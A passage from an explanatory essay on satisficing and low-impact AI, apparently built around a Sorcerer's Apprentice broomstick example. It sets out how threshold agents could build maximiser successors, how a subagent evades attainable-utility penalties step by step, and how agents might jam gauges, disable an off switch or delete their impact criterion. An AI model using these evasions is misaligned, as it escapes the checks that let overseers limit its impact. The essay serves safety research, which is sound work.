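A simpler remedy is to require an estimate somewhat higher than 0.95. The table shows how this works when the estimation error has a standard deviation of 0.02.

| Required estimate | A plan with true probability 0.93 passes | At least one of 100 such plans passes | A plan with true probability 0.97 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 16% | almost 100% | 84% |
| 0.97 | 2.3% | 90% | 50% |
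| 0.99 | 0.13% | 13% | 16% |

A margin of 0.02 rejects half of the good plans and still lets through at least one bad plan nine times out of ten. A margin of 0.04 keeps out most bad plans but also rejects five good plans out of six. The broomstick would then often have to use a more disruptive plan or, if no plan qualified, fall back on flooding the workshop.

Ben-Haim measures a choice's robustness by dividing the margin between the estimate and the threshold by the size of the possible error. If the threshold is 0.95, a plan with an estimate of exactly 0.95 has no robustness, and one with an estimate of 0.96 and an error size of 0.005 is more robust than one with an estimate of 0.98 and an error size of 0.02. Requiring a certain amount of robustness is the same as requiring a margin of a given number of standard deviations. Kim and Jang object that this number has no meaning for the person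 who has to choose it. They prefer to limit the probability of going over budget directly, and to use sample size to work out how wrong the estimated probability could be.

Applied to the broomstick, their bound for N plans with n independent trial runs each is

P(any estimate is wrong by more than δ) ≤ 2N × exp(−2nδ²).

To be 99% sure that all 100 estimates are within 0.02 of the truth, the broomstick needs about 12,400 runs of each plan. With 10,000 plans it needs about 18,100, so 100 times as many plans require only about 46% more runs of each. The bound is very cautious because it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. In this example, 1,000 runs of each plan would be plenty. The standard deviation of each estimate would fall to 0.008, and a required estimate of 0.97 would be five standard deviations above the bad plans' true success rate.

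More testing therefore works better than a larger margin, if the broomstick can test its plans without much impact. But testing alone can't confirm that a plan meets a very high threshold. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) points out that N samples can't guarantee a failure rate of 1/N or less without much stronger assumptions, so a thousand runs alone can't confirm a threshold of 0.999.

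Cautious margins also reduce performance. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), agents trained with such a margin and a 2% limit on violations ended up well below the limit in most cases but earned less reward. A margin also moves the jump without removing it. If the broomstick requires an estimate of 0.97, the neighbour can threaten to lower the estimate from 0.971 to 0.969.

### Smoothing the jump

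The gradual broomstick has no jump to exploit, but its designer has to set an exchange rate between impact and success, which a threshold was supposed to avoid. Here the rate is 900 units of impact per unit of success probability between 0.94 and 0.96. The broomstick will also sometimes accept a 0.949 chance of success to reduce impact. It still violates independence, because its score isn't proportional to the probability of success. Spreading the slope over a wider range makes errors and threats matter less. If the slope covers the whole range from 0 to 1, the broomstick becomes an ordinary maximiser with a fixed penalty for impact.

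Randomising also removes the jump. If pouring has a 0.949 chance of success, the broomstick can pour with probability 0.976 and divert the stream with probability 0.024. Its overall chance of success is then 0.95, and its expected impact is 1.22 instead of 10. The neighbour's threat is then worth only about 0.2 units. But randomising also led the broomstick to fail on purpose, and it works only if the broomstick accepts the result of the draw.

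### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

An estimate that wavers around 0.95 could make the broomstick start digging a channel to the stream, go back to the bucket, and start digging again. Thermostats avoid this problem by switching on and off at different temperatures. Similarly, the broomstick could adopt a plan only at an estimate of 0.96 or more and abandon it only below 0.94. The neighbour would then have to lower the estimate by more than 0.02 to make the broomstick abandon a plan it had just adopted.

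However, Mickey may now get a 0.941 chance of success when he asked for 0.95. Setting the limits at 0.97 and 0.95 avoids that, but stops the broomstick from starting some good plans. Two broomsticks with the same estimate of 0.95 may also act differently because one has already begun. A dishonest seller has to fool the broomstick only once, since it keeps using his bucket unless the estimate falls below the lower limit.

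### Checking success independently

The broomstick could retest its chosen plan on fresh data. The data must be fresh because, as *A q-Tsallis Safe Approximation for Chance-Constrained Programs* (2026) explains, investment portfolios that meet a risk limit on the data used to select them may not meet it under different conditions.

A second test that is as accurate as the first lets a bad plan through 16% of the time. How much this helps depends as much on how many plans the broomstick can try as on the quality of the test. It is a large improvement if the broomstick has to stop and ask Mickey when its plan fails. If it can move on to the next of its 16 plans instead, the chance that a bad plan eventually passes is about 94%.

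Independent gauges also make tampering harder for a broomstick that aims at readings. Assume that every gauge must read "full", that the gauges are accurate unless jammed, and that each attempt to jam one works 99% of the time. With five gauges, the broomstick can jam them all with probability 0.951 and an impact of 0.5, so it still prefers jamming to pouring. With six, the probability falls to 0.941, which is below the threshold, so the broomstick pours. But the extra gauges would be useless if a single method could falsify all six readings at once, such as cutting a shared wire or frightening the person who reads them.

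## Does minimising impact stop the agent from building a maximiser?

So far, the broomstick has filled the cauldron itself. A more capable agent could create a successor to do the job, either by building another agent or by rewriting itself. The successor needn't share the original agent's threshold or its concern for impact, so the original could fill the cauldron by creating a maximiser.

### Armstrong's argument

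Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, warned that satisficers may be as dangerous as maximisers for this reason. His satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. If its utility is the number of paperclips and its target is 9, it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. It doesn't make more, and it doesn't obsessively count the ones it has. But if it can rewrite itself, it has an easy way to reach the target, because in general

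E[U | there is an agent maximising U] ≥ E[U | there is an agent satisficing U].

A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes a worse one. (Armstrong makes an exception for cases where others punish an agent for being a maximiser.) A satisficer that has found a complicated strategy for reaching its target could instead turn itself into a maximiser and leave the strategy to that maximiser, which may be much less work.

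The inequality proves less than the title claims, because it shows only that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to the satisficer, and so is anything else that reaches the target. In *Reflective stability*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes such an agent as reflectively consistent, because it approves of building another satisficer, but not reflectively stable, because it may also approve of building a maximiser.

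One reader asked why a satisficer that already expects to reach its target would change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser meets the target, whereas staying a satisficer might not. If staying a satisficer always met the target, the agent could do that forever and never get anything done.

A commenter called BruceyB then found a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer whose target is an expected total of 9 paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9, or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would have to accept the 9, so her expected total is 8.5. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and get 10, which raises her expected total to 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser.

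Sally's trouble comes from reapplying her threshold after the toss, just as the broomstick did when it paid to avoid hearing about a leak. If she chose a complete plan at the start and carried her promise forward, she would aim for 8 after losing and 10 after winning, without having to rewrite anything. Readers of the post noticed this, and one added that such an agent still differs from a maximiser because its original tie-breaking rule applies whenever several plans reach the target. Even if Sally doesn't plan ahead, she only has to bind herself to refuse one prize.

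Other readers objected that a satisficer's limit belongs inside its utility function. An agent that maximises E[min(paperclips, 9)] is already a maximiser, so it has no need to become one. Armstrong accepted this and thought that only the definition was in dispute. But the two kinds of agent would choose different successors. Armstrong's satisficer caps the expected number, so it would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which is ten on average. The agent that caps each outcome would reject that gamble, so an ordinary paperclip maximiser, which might take it, would be a poor successor. The capped lexicographic agent therefore has a reason not to become a maximiser of uncapped value. This does little to make the agent safe, because maximising expected capped value was enough to make it flood the workshop.

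### Helpers and undefined behaviour

A commenter called Tyler thought the title misidentified the danger. A simple and effective way to reach a target is often to build a maximising helper that gathers resources, and the helper may carry on unsupervised after its maker is satisfied. The satisficer doesn't have to change itself or want to be different, so a ban on self-modification would not be enough. Another reader pointed out that a satisficer that can't edit its own code might still build a maximiser, or a self-replicating paperclip machine that is far from a maximiser but still extremely dangerous.

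By 2015 Armstrong had decided that the real problem with satisficers was their undefined behaviour. He imagined one that only has to press a button within the next minute. It could just press the button, but it could also turn itself into a maximiser of almost anything, as long as the maximiser pressed the button first. Or it could press the button after sending out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese. All of these meet the target, so a designer who wants the agent to do the minimum has to build in that requirement.

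These problems need different remedies. Planning ahead is enough for Sally, but Tyler's satisficer needs a reason to avoid dangerous tools, and the button-presser needs a rule for choosing among acceptable plans, such as minimising impact. In the 2011 discussion, one reader had already suggested that a satisficer might be safe if someone could specify such a rule well enough.

### Three ways to fill the cauldron

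Suppose the broomstick has three plans. It can carry the water itself, build a pump that runs until its battery is flat, or build a maximiser whose goal is to keep the cauldron full for ever. The maximiser fills the cauldron neatly by 1pm and then, to keep it full, starts work on the river. The table gives invented figures for three ways of measuring impact.

| Plan | P(success) | Impact, counting everything | Impact until 1pm | Impact, ignoring what successors do |
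|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the water | 0.96 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Build a pump | 0.97 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Build a maximiser | 0.999 | 10,001 | 1 | 0.4 |

With a required probability of 0.95, all three plans are acceptable. A probability-threshold agent that counts all impact carries the water. If it counts impact only until the task ends, it builds the maximiser, which does the task well and has done no damage by then. It also builds the maximiser if it ignores its successors' impact, because writing a short program disturbs the world less than carrying water.

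Counting impact over a longer period helps only if the period covers the maximiser's damage. If the broomstick counts impact for a year, it could build a maximiser with orders to touch nothing but the cauldron for that year. A fixed period therefore gives the agent a reason to prefer successors that do their damage after it ends. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the subject, lists the choice of period among the unsolved difficulties. If the agent counts impact for ever, even lifting a finger has a large impact, because it eventually changes the weather and who is born. Naiff and Goel therefore conclude that a measure should count only predictable effects. Such a measure should still count the maximiser's effects, because the broomstick can foresee that they will be large, even though it can't foresee exactly what the maximiser will do to the river.

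The agent must also compare the results with the right alternative. Arbital's measure compares them with a world in which the AI never acts. Some other measures compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on. If a broomstick using one of these other measures builds the maximiser at noon, then by 12:01 the maximiser will dam the river whether or not the broomstick does anything more, so the dam doesn't count towards the impact of the broomstick's later actions. The broomstick can count the dam only at the moment of building, and only if it looks far enough ahead.

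Even a perfect impact measure can prevent the agent from building a maximiser only if the agent stops preferring higher chances of success at some level that a less disruptive plan can reach. If Mickey raises the required probability to 0.98, only the maximiser qualifies, and the broomstick builds it despite an impact of 10,001. The capped lexicographic agent builds it in every column of the table, because the maximiser offers the highest chance of success, 0.999.

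When minimising impact does work, it also makes the agent wary of helpers it doesn't fully understand. Suppose a better pump has an impact of 1.5, but a one in 10,000 chance of behaving like the maximiser. Its expected impact is then about 2.5, so the broomstick still carries the water itself.

### How a subagent escapes the penalty

One well-known impact measure fails in a less obvious way. Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed, penalises an agent for changing its own ability to achieve goals other than its task. Naiff and Goel write the penalty as

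Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where s is the current situation and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the best expected score the agent could get on goal i if it took action a now and pursued goal i from then on. An agent that amasses power becomes better at achieving almost any goal, so the penalty should discourage it from doing so.

Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, shows how an agent can get round this by building a subagent, a successor that works alongside it. In his example, a robot on a grid gets a reward when any robot reaches a blue button, and a penalty that depends on how quickly the first robot could reach a red button. The first robot can reach the parts for a second one.

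1. The first robot assembles the second one without legs. Its quickest way to the red button is still to walk there, so its ability hasn't changed and the penalty is zero.
2. It programs the second robot to do nothing for two turns and then do as it pleases.
3. It attaches the legs. It could still walk to the red button without interference, so the penalty is still zero.
4. From then on it does nothing. Since the penalty compares its action with doing nothing, the penalty stays at zero whatever the second robot does.

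The last step fails if the comparison is with a world in which the first robot never acted, but much of the loophole remains. The first robot starts eight squares from the red button. If each turn of delay reduces the value of pressing the button by 10%, the robot's initial ability to press it is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. Walking past on an adjacent square would raise that ability to 0.9 and incur a penalty of 0.47, so the robot takes a long detour to the blue button. The second robot can take the short route, because the penalty depends only on where the first robot is. It still isn't allowed to press the red button on its way, but it can gain the power to do so, which the penalty was supposed to prevent.

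Counting the second robot's abilities as well would require defining in advance what a subagent is. Armstrong points out that a rolling boulder could do the same job as the robot. We can't sensibly ask how quickly a boulder could reach the red button if it decided to.

The trick only works if the first robot gives up control of the second, which makes matters worse for the designer. If the second robot obeyed orders, the first could get the red button pressed by shouting "go south!", and this would count as an ability of its own. A penalty meant to keep an agent weak can thus reward it for building a strong successor that it can't stop.

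Armstrong argues that the agent can evade the penalty by restricting its own future actions, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future. For example, a robot that made itself unable to turn while walking could pass the red button without a penalty or a helper. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could persuade a human to do the work instead of building anything.

If the broomstick used this measure, its second goal of minimising impact could lead it to build a maximiser. In one version of Armstrong's example, building the second robot has a lower penalty than any other way of reaching the blue button. The broomstick minimises impact exactly, so it would choose the option with the lowest penalty even if the difference were tiny. If several successors tied at zero, a third rule that broke ties in favour of more water would make it pick the maximiser.

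### Proposed repairs

One repair is to measure changes in the world instead of changes in the agent's abilities. Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had earlier proposed a measure that tracks billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and compares them with their expected values if nobody had switched the AI on. A change in the price counts the same whether the agent or its successor causes it. Armstrong finds that subagents don't defeat this measure. They also don't defeat penalties for losing abilities, because an agent that gives its only legs to an independent successor really can do less. Measures based on facts about the world have other flaws, but they seem to be the most direct way to close the loophole.

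Turner suggested keeping the focus on ability but penalising the agent for becoming better at its own task. To keep this penalty at zero, a successor would have to leave the agent no better at its task, so building one would seem pointless. Ofer, another participant in the discussion, pointed out a way round this too, which Armstrong then described. The agent programs the successor to hold the agent back for one turn if the successor is finished on time, and to start work at once if it is finished a turn late. At every step, continuing to build then has the same expected result as pausing for a turn, so the penalty is zero. Once the successor exists, the agent does nothing and is never penalised again. Turner agreed that the underlying problem was real, but thought someone might still find a design without it.

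In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader considered removing the comparison with doing nothing, so that the agent is penalised for every ability it has, but feared that the agent would then try to stop people from becoming too good at the goals in the penalty. The reader thought the loophole exists because the formula doesn't distinguish humans from subagents. If Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, who is responsible depends on Carl's age and much else, and the reader expected robust measures to need similar detail about their surroundings. Turner replied that responsibility was a distraction and that simple measures already work in complex environments. In the broomstick example, at least, a measure that compares whole worlds counts the flood regardless of who is to blame.

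### Would the agent delete its second goal?

An agent that can rewrite itself could also drop the secondary criterion and keep everything else, to save the effort of calculating impact.

The capped agent would delete its impact criterion for the smallest gain in its chance of success. It could instead calculate impact only when two options tie, but checking for ties also takes a little effort, and because success has strict priority, saving even that effort is reason enough to delete the criterion. The agent keeps the criterion only if the saved effort makes no difference to its chance of success, or if rewriting itself is at least as likely to introduce a fault as to help. The deletion does little harm, though, because exact ties are so rare, so a designer would gain almost nothing by forbidding it.

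The probability-threshold agent has a good reason to keep its second goal of minimising impact, which decides nearly all its choices. In the broomstick's original menu, four options have at least a 95% chance of success, with impacts of 2, 5, 100 and 300. If the broomstick deleted the second goal and picked among these four at random, its expected impact would rise from 2 to about 102. No plausible saving in electricity would offset that increase.

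There are two exceptions. If working out the impact of every plan took so long that the chance of success fell from 0.951 to 0.949, the broomstick would have to save time, probably by estimating impact more roughly, since it wants the version with the least expected impact among those that meet the threshold. The second exception is more worrying. If no plan reaches 0.95, perhaps because the cauldron may have a hidden crack, the broomstick puts success first, as the capped agent does, and deletes its second goal for the slightest gain in the chance of success. If Mickey later brings a sound cauldron, the broomstick can meet the threshold again, but it no longer cares about impact.

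*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether agents that can change their own code would do so. Roughly, its result implies that a nearly perfectly rational agent either doesn't modify itself or loses very little by its original standards. The result doesn't cover agents with more limited reasoning, which may change themselves for the worse. It also doesn't protect the capped agent's second goal, because deleting that goal is an improvement by the agent's own standards.

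The agent might also keep the criterion but change its model of the world so that every plan appears to have low impact. Naiff and Goel think the incentive to do this is even stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because an agent that wrongly believes its impact is low is also freer to pursue its task. As with a falsified estimate of success, the broomstick avoids this if it judges the change by its current model.

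The probability-threshold agent's first goal is flat above the threshold, so a maximiser does as well on it as anything else, and only impact counts against building one. A designer could change the first goal so that a maximiser does badly on it. *Agents that don't become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017) argues that agents that maximise f(E[U]), a function of expected utility, generally don't turn themselves into maximisers. For example, if f rises up to a 0.95 chance of success and then falls, a successor that pushes the chance to 0.999 is worse than one that stops at 0.95. But then the broomstick would also work to lower a chance that was too high, as the doubly bounded satisficer does, perhaps by knocking a hole in a cauldron that rain had already filled.

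### A poor ally and a weak enemy

In *Defining a limited satisficer*, Armstrong wants a satisficer with goal u to give little help to a u-maximiser and little resistance to a u-minimiser, an agent that tries to make u as low as possible. A satisficer that gives little help to u-maximisers has little reason to build one.

Later in 2015 he proposed a way to produce such an agent. It uses two maximisers that disagree about a second goal, v, which could be almost anything.

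- The designer wants u to be high and v to be low. It can affect the world only by designing the satisficer, and it has to do so before it learns what u and v are. It does know that u can easily get close to its maximum.
- The verifier wants v to be high and cares very slightly about u. It may one day be released into the world, and its only decision now is whether to allow the design.

The designer won't propose a satisficer that would noticeably raise v, and the verifier will veto one that would noticeably lower it. The satisficer that gets through should therefore bring u close to its maximum and leave v roughly unchanged. Neither the designer nor the satisficer's plan can be fitted to a particular v, so this should amount to a general requirement of low impact. Building a maximiser would use up resources that matter for almost any v, so the verifier should veto a satisficer that would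 build one.

A commenter objected that if none of the possible goals v resembles human values, the satisficer could destroy what humans care about without affecting any of those goals. Armstrong answered that the satisficer would have to kill or neutralise people to do that, and that a world without human opposition is much easier for a v-maximiser to control, whatever v is. The verifier, which may become such a maximiser, would notice the difference.

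The commenter then described a lottery that seems to get past this answer. Suppose there are 100 possible goals, and without the satisficer each has a 1% chance of ending up in control of the world. The satisficer picks one at random and builds a maximiser for it. Each goal still has a 1% chance, so its expected value hasn't changed and neither maximiser objects. Yet the world is now controlled by a maximiser whose goal is very probably nothing like ours. The lottery works because each goal's gains and losses cancel in its expected value. They wouldn't cancel under Arbital's measure, which averages the distance between worlds. If every result of the lottery is far from the world in which the AI does nothing, the average distance is large.

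The broomstick with a required probability of success satisfies half of Armstrong's wish list. It is a poor ally, because it does nothing if someone else's maximiser is already likely enough to fill the cauldron, but it isn't a weak enemy. A reader of Armstrong's list pointed out that a satisficer with a fixed threshold would use everything it has against a minimiser that made the threshold hard to reach. Suppose a rival keeps tipping out the water, which reduces the chance of success to 0.6 for carrying and 0.7 for the pump. If a maximiser would still have a 0.96 chance, building one is the only plan that meets the threshold, so the broomstick builds it. If a maximiser would have only a 0.8 chance, no plan meets the threshold, and the broomstick still builds it because it falls back on maximising its chance of success.

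Armstrong replied that this is the behaviour he wanted to avoid. People who imagine a satisficer usually look at how hard the problem is before they set the threshold, and he wanted the agent to do the same, so that it would settle for less when success became harder to achieve. A cruder safeguard is to forbid any plan with an expected impact above, say, 20 unless Mickey approves it. Without his approval, the broomstick would build the pump and accept a 0.7 chance of success. But the impact limit then takes priority over the task, so Mickey has to know roughly how much impact an acceptable plan needs, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

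## Which second goal makes the agent modest?

In every example so far, the broomstick's impact score has measured what Mickey wants it to measure. A real designer has to supply a formula for that score. A probability-threshold agent stops improving its chance of success once it reaches the required level, but it still optimises its second goal without limit, looking for the plan with the lowest impact score. Whether the agent is modest therefore depends on which plan scores lowest under the formula. Arbital warns that a naive impact measure may be lowest in a strange outcome, such as a universe in which the AI has frozen all matter in place.

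### Five ways to fill a cauldron

Suppose the broomstick can't randomise and has five plans, each certain to leave the cauldron full at 1pm. The figures are invented. "Effort" counts only the broomstick's own work. The next two columns give the change in the world compared with two reference points. The last column gives the share of ordinary water carriers who would do the job that way, and the remaining 8.7% of carriers fail.

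| Plan | Minutes | Effort | Change from a world without the broomstick | Change from how things were at the start | Ordinary carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the water and stop | 20 | 20 | 2 | 5 | 90% |
| Open the sluice and flood the workshop | 1 | 2 | 100 | 103 | 0.1% |
| Frighten the apprentice into carrying it | 25 | 0.1 | 6 | 9 | 1% |
| Carry the water, then tip it out after 1pm | 20 | 21 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.1% |
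| Carry the water, then seal the workshop | 20 | 25 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.1% |

Without a secondary criterion, all five plans tie and Mickey can't predict which he will get. One of the five floods the workshop, so choosing at random is risky here, though it would be safer if harmful plans were rare. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* that random choice can be a useful safety measure by itself, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

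An agent that minimises the expected time to finish opens the sluice, and one that minimises its own effort frightens the apprentice. Drastic plans usually take a lot of time and work, so both criteria tend to discourage them, but less so as an agent becomes more capable. In *Defining a limited satisficer*, Armstrong suggests a test: imagine giving the agent destructive powers that take no time or effort to use, and see whether it would use them. If the agent that minimises time could save one second by pressing a button that destroyed the village, it would press it. To pass the test, an agent needs a secondary criterion that takes into account what happens to the world.

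### Least change, but compared with what?

Arbital's impact measure compares the result of a plan with a world in which the AI does nothing. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) also look for a general definition of low impact that would stop a powerful AI from changing the world extensively, even if its goal is dangerous.

By this measure, the best plan in the table is to fill the cauldron and tip the water out a minute after the deadline. Whatever Mickey would have done with the water counts as change, so the broomstick prevents it. This is called offsetting. In Arbital's example, an AI cures cancer and then acts to keep the annual death statistics where they were.

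Mickey could redefine success so that the cauldron has to stay full until he has used it. That works for one cauldron, but in general he would have to list every consequence he wants the agent to leave alone. Exempting every consequence of the task allows too much. If the task is to paint cars pink, the paint might contain self-replicating nanomachines, and their spread would be exempt too. According to Arbital, it is doubtful that any formula can distinguish that spread from people noticing their pink cars without some judgement about which effects are good.

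The agent could instead compare the world with how it was at the start. But people eat lunch and move tools whether or not the broomstick is there, and all of that would now count as impact, so the broomstick seals the workshop to stop anyone from changing anything. Comparing with a world without the AI leads to a subtler version of this problem. The AI might edit its programmers so that they do what they would have done without it, or build a weather-control system so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather.

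*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested three such reference points, or baselines, in small grid worlds. In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square. Taking the dish off the belt doesn't change how quickly the agent can get there. In another, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. The table shows what agents learned to do when penalised for making other states of the world harder to reach, with states that take longer to reach counting for less.

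| Baseline | Compares the present with | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world at the outset | takes the dish away | saves the vase |
| Inaction | the world if the agent had never acted | leaves the dish | saves the vase, then puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | the world if the agent had skipped its last action | leaves the dish | saves the vase |

Agents without any penalty usually left the sushi alone and almost always kept the vase safe, so using the wrong baseline was worse than using no impact measure. The starting-state baseline treats an eaten meal as damage because the meal can't be restored. The inaction baseline treats an intact vase as a deviation because the vase would have broken without the agent. The stepwise baseline penalises each change once, when the agent makes it. The agent gains nothing by reversing the change later, so a broomstick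 using this baseline would carry the water and stop.

Penalising each effect only once has its own disadvantages. If the broomstick opens the door to fetch water, an open door becomes the default and the broomstick has no reason to close it. The penalty can also miss delayed effects, for example if the broomstick builds a maximiser that later dams the river. Krakovna and colleagues deal with delayed effects by comparing two predicted futures, one with the agent's last action and one without it, assuming the agent does nothing afterwards. This works only if doing nothing is reasonably safe. An agent driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, which would be wrecked anyway.

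These agents traded reward against the penalty at some rate. For each penalty and grid world, the researchers tried eight rates from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best by a standard the agents couldn't observe. A threshold agent has no such rate to tune. It takes the lowest-impact plan that meets the threshold, so a flaw in the penalty that tuning might hide would affect it in full.

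Measuring impact against inaction also goes wrong if someone else would step in. Arbital credits Armstrong with the example of two AIs that share a task, each ready to take over if the other stops. If both plan to flood a workshop, each calculates that the flood would happen without it, and so puts its own impact at almost zero.

### Free to steer the weather

If the impact measure counts the movement of every molecule, lifting a bucket scores about as high as any action could, because weather is chaotic and even that small disturbance changes next year's weather. Deliberately causing a hurricane then adds almost nothing to the score. Arbital points out that an agent with a crude model of the world might be modest in training, and only later discover that all its actions already have the maximum impact.

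Naiff and Goel's remedy of counting only predictable effects compares forecasts instead of results. The forecast for next year is the same whether or not the broomstick lifts a bucket, but it changes if the broomstick sets out to cause a hurricane. Arbital raises the concern that such a measure would permit releasing poison as long as nobody knows who will be hurt. Measuring the total number of victims would include that harm, because the agent can foresee the total even if it can't name the people.

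Comparing forecasts still doesn't detect the lottery in which a satisficer builds a maximiser for a random goal, because each goal's chances stay the same. A designer might need both this comparison and Arbital's measure, which detects the lottery but not the hurricane.

### Options lost and power gained

An agent could also count the options it destroys. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

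R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves,

where N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y and γ is a number up to 1. With γ = 1, this is the best available chance of ever reaching y. If s is the present state and b is the baseline, the simplest penalty is 1 − R(s; b), which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline.

Any irreversible action brings this penalty to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more for nothing. In a grid world where the agent had to push a box out of its way, agents with this penalty pushed the box into a corner for good, whichever baseline they used. A better measure, relative reachability, averages the loss over all states x:

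(1/number of states) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Once the box is in a corner, the agent can't reach any state in which the box is elsewhere, so agents using this measure took a slightly longer route and pushed the box to a spot where they could still move it. Attainable utility preservation, the measure based on the agent's ability to achieve other goals, also passed the box test.

A fourth grid world tested whether the penalty should count gains in options as well as losses. An off switch would end the run before the agent reached its goal unless the agent disabled it. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losing options disabled the switch, since staying on gave them more options than being switched off. Agents penalised for gains as well left it alone. But penalising gains also discourages useful changes.

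At the extreme, an agent that minimises lost options keeps as much as possible reversible. This seems modest, but the formula weights every state equally, while people care far more about some states than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, but this brings back the value judgements that a general measure was meant to avoid. The formula also counts only the agent's own options, which is how a subagent can escape the penalty.

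A designer who mainly fears power-seeking could count only gains, by averaging max(V(s) − V(b), 0) over a list of goals, where V is the best score the agent could achieve on a goal. This criterion doesn't penalise the agent for breaking things. Flooding the workshop scores zero because it doesn't make the broomstick better at achieving other goals.

### Doing what an ordinary carrier would do

Dima and colleagues also consider keeping the agent close to a default policy, perhaps one that it learned by watching people do similar tasks. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single choice is the expected value of

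log(π(a) / p(a)),

where π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a and p(a) is the probability under the default policy. A broomstick that carries the water for certain has a divergence of log(1/0.9), or about 0.1. Opening the sluice has a divergence of log(1/0.001), or 6.9.

This criterion works unusually well at its extreme. If the broomstick can randomise and needs a 95% chance of success, the least divergent policy is to copy ordinary carriers but use each of their successful plans more often by the same factor. Ordinary carriers succeed 91.3% of the time, so the factor is 0.95/0.913, or 1.04. The broomstick then opens the sluice on 1.04 days in 1,000, compared with one day in 1,000 for an ordinary carrier.

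The protection weakens as tasks get harder. If ordinary carriers succeeded only once in a million attempts, the factor would be 950,000. If half of those successes came from opening the sluice, the broomstick would open it 47.5% of the time. The default policy gives no guidance on a task that nobody has ever managed. The broomstick also copies the carriers' bad habits, so it will occasionally frighten the apprentice.

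### Aiming at a range

SatisfIA, the project that gives its agents targets, uses the example of an AI that keeps global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. The project distinguishes such targets from satisficing, in which the agent still has a "more is better" function but stops trying to increase it at some point.

The 2024 paper by Dima, project leader Jobst Heitzig and colleagues extends the project's method to several quantities at once. For example, a shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. Mickey might want the broomstick to put an expected 90 to 100 litres in the cauldron and at most 2 litres on the floor.

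1. Before starting, it finds a few simple policies whose expected results surround a point inside the target. It needs one more policy than there are quantities, so here three policies form the corners of a triangle.
2. At each step it picks one action freely, by any criterion it likes, and one further action in the direction of each corner.
3. For each of these actions, it moves the target, and shrinks it if necessary, so that it fits within what the three policies could still achieve afterwards.
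4. It chooses among the actions at random, with probabilities that keep the average of the new targets inside the old one and make the free choice as likely as possible.

Dima and colleagues prove that the agent still meets its target in expectation, under the same conditions as with a single quantity, whichever criterion it uses for its free choice. The computing time needed to prepare for a task is proportional to the number of possible transitions between states. After that, the time per step grows with the number of available actions but not with the number of states. They couldn't prove how many attempts it takes to find the initial policies, but in 1,000 random test worlds for each number of quantities d from one to eight, the average was below 2d + 1. These tests measured how much computation was needed and didn't examine whether the agents behaved safely.

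The target can also be a set of limits on probabilities, such as at least a 95% chance of a full cauldron and at most a 1% chance of a flood. That is another way to limit harm without choosing an exchange rate.

The guarantee covers only averages. An agent that pours 0 or 190 litres with equal probability delivers 95 litres in expectation, so the researchers suggest preferring actions that keep the variance low. They also propose a safety criterion called disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, or if it broke down. It is the entropy of the future under the policy that maximises that entropy:

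H(s) = log Σₐ exp(H(s, a)), with H(s, a) = E[−log P(s′ | s, a) + H(s′)].

Here s′ is the next state, and H is zero once the task is over. If each choice leads for certain to a different state, H is the logarithm of the number of futures the agent could bring about. An agent that minimised H would avoid places where it could cause chaos, and at the extreme might shut itself in a cupboard. But H ignores how bad each future is. Throwing ten dice has an entropy of 17.9, while a match that may or may not burn down the village adds at most 0.7.

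Criteria that look only one step ahead can backfire as well. Suppose the broomstick needs 20 buckets in six hours and can carry eight an hour. If it always does as little in the current hour as it can while keeping the target within reach, it carries nothing for three hours, four buckets in the fourth, and its maximum of eight in each of the last two.

Dima and colleagues advise against fully minimising any of these criteria. Their agent would choose an action with probability proportional to exp(−β × score), so actions with lower scores are more likely but never certain. If the score is the change from a world without the broomstick and β = 0.5, an agent choosing among the five plans carries the water and stops 28% of the time, and carries it but tips it out afterwards 60% of the time. It almost never opens the sluice. This rule therefore protects well against plans that the measure correctly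 scores as terrible, but less well against bad plans that it scores as excellent.

### Leaving people able to do more

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, consider how much an agent leaves people able to do, instead of how little it changes. They define the power of person h in situation s as

W(h, s) = log₂ Σ V(h, s, g)^ζ, summed over the possible goals g,

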